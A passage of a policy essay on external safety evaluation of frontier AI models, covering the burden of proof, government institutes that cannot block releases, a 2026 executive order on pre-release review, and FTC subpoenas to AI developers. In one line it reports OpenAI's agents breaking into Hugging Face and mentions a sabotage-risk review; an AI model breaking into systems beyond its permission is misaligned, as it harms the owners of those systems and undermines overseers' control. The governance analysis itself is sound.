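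*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* disputes the assumption behind rules like this, arguing that evaluation lets companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that it is safe. The essay also notes that the UK institute says its own tests are not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety.

The essay is right about where the burden of proof lies today. But moving all of it to the developer would amount to a ban on new frontier models, because no developer could meet a strict demand for proof. As Barnett and Thiergart pointed out, tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Some people want such a ban. For everyone else, a middle course would be to require the developer to make specific safety claims, backed by evidence, and to hold the model back if an evaluator refuted one of them. Apollo's agreement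 with OpenAI already includes specific claims, but it doesn't require OpenAI to hold a model back if one is refuted.

### Government testers without a veto

The two best-known government institutes both test models' cyber, biological and chemical abilities, as well as their safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Neither institute can block a release based on its findings. The British institute could publish that it had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards, and the publicity may have put some pressure on OpenAI, but the institute had no legal power to make the company wait.

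The American centre has reportedly lost even the ability to publish. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department. In November it still had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

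Closer contact with the White House could help a finding reach someone with the power to act on it. It could also let officials with a political interest in a company's success or failure decide which findings matter. Since the centre no longer publishes, outsiders can't tell which is happening.

A separate federal process could give the government more influence over releases. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, if the developer agrees. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency had to design classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold at which the process covers a model. The order explicitly states that it gives no authority to create licences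 or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He may be right in practice. Soon after the order, export controls kept two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from their users. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic was expected to reactivate them once the Commerce Department gave permission. So the American government can take a frontier model out of use even without a law written for the purpose, and a developer that knows this may not feel free to refuse a "voluntary" review.

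The government has more power than any evaluator, but nobody outside it can see how evidence informs its use of that power. The administration finished its framework for reviewing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

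There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but it is harder to justify secrecy about which models the process covers or what happens when one does badly. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, broadly supported the order but worried that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is in conflict with. He named Anthropic as an example, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). Publishing the criteria would protect developers from this and let the public see when an official had overlooked a bad result.

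### What the FTC can demand

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, doesn't test models before release, but unlike private evaluators, it can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

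A private evaluator in the same position has to ask the developer to cooperate. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, METR was able to investigate the agents responsible because OpenAI allowed it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites that investigation in arguing that outsiders should have access to developers' systems and staff. But when Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power, METR could not require the company to carry it out.

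A company can challenge an FTC subpoena, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution. METR had no such protection when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report and had to take many of the company's answers on trust.

The FTC is still a poor substitute for an evaluator. Its inquiry began only in summer 2026, after some of the incidents, and such investigations can take years. Its lawyers would need technical help to judge whether a monitoring system was adequate. METR's staff could help, but they might hesitate because of their confidentiality agreements and their need for future access.

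The agency's authority also covers unfair or deceptive business practices, not dangerous models as such. Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness because lawyers can compare a company's public statements with its documents. If a developer kept advertising a safeguard after an evaluator privately reported that it didn't work, the report could be important evidence that the company knew.

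A developer that publishes detailed safety commitments gives the FTC more statements to hold it to than one that promises nothing. Unless the law requires every developer to make such commitments, the inquiry may therefore lead some of them to promise less.
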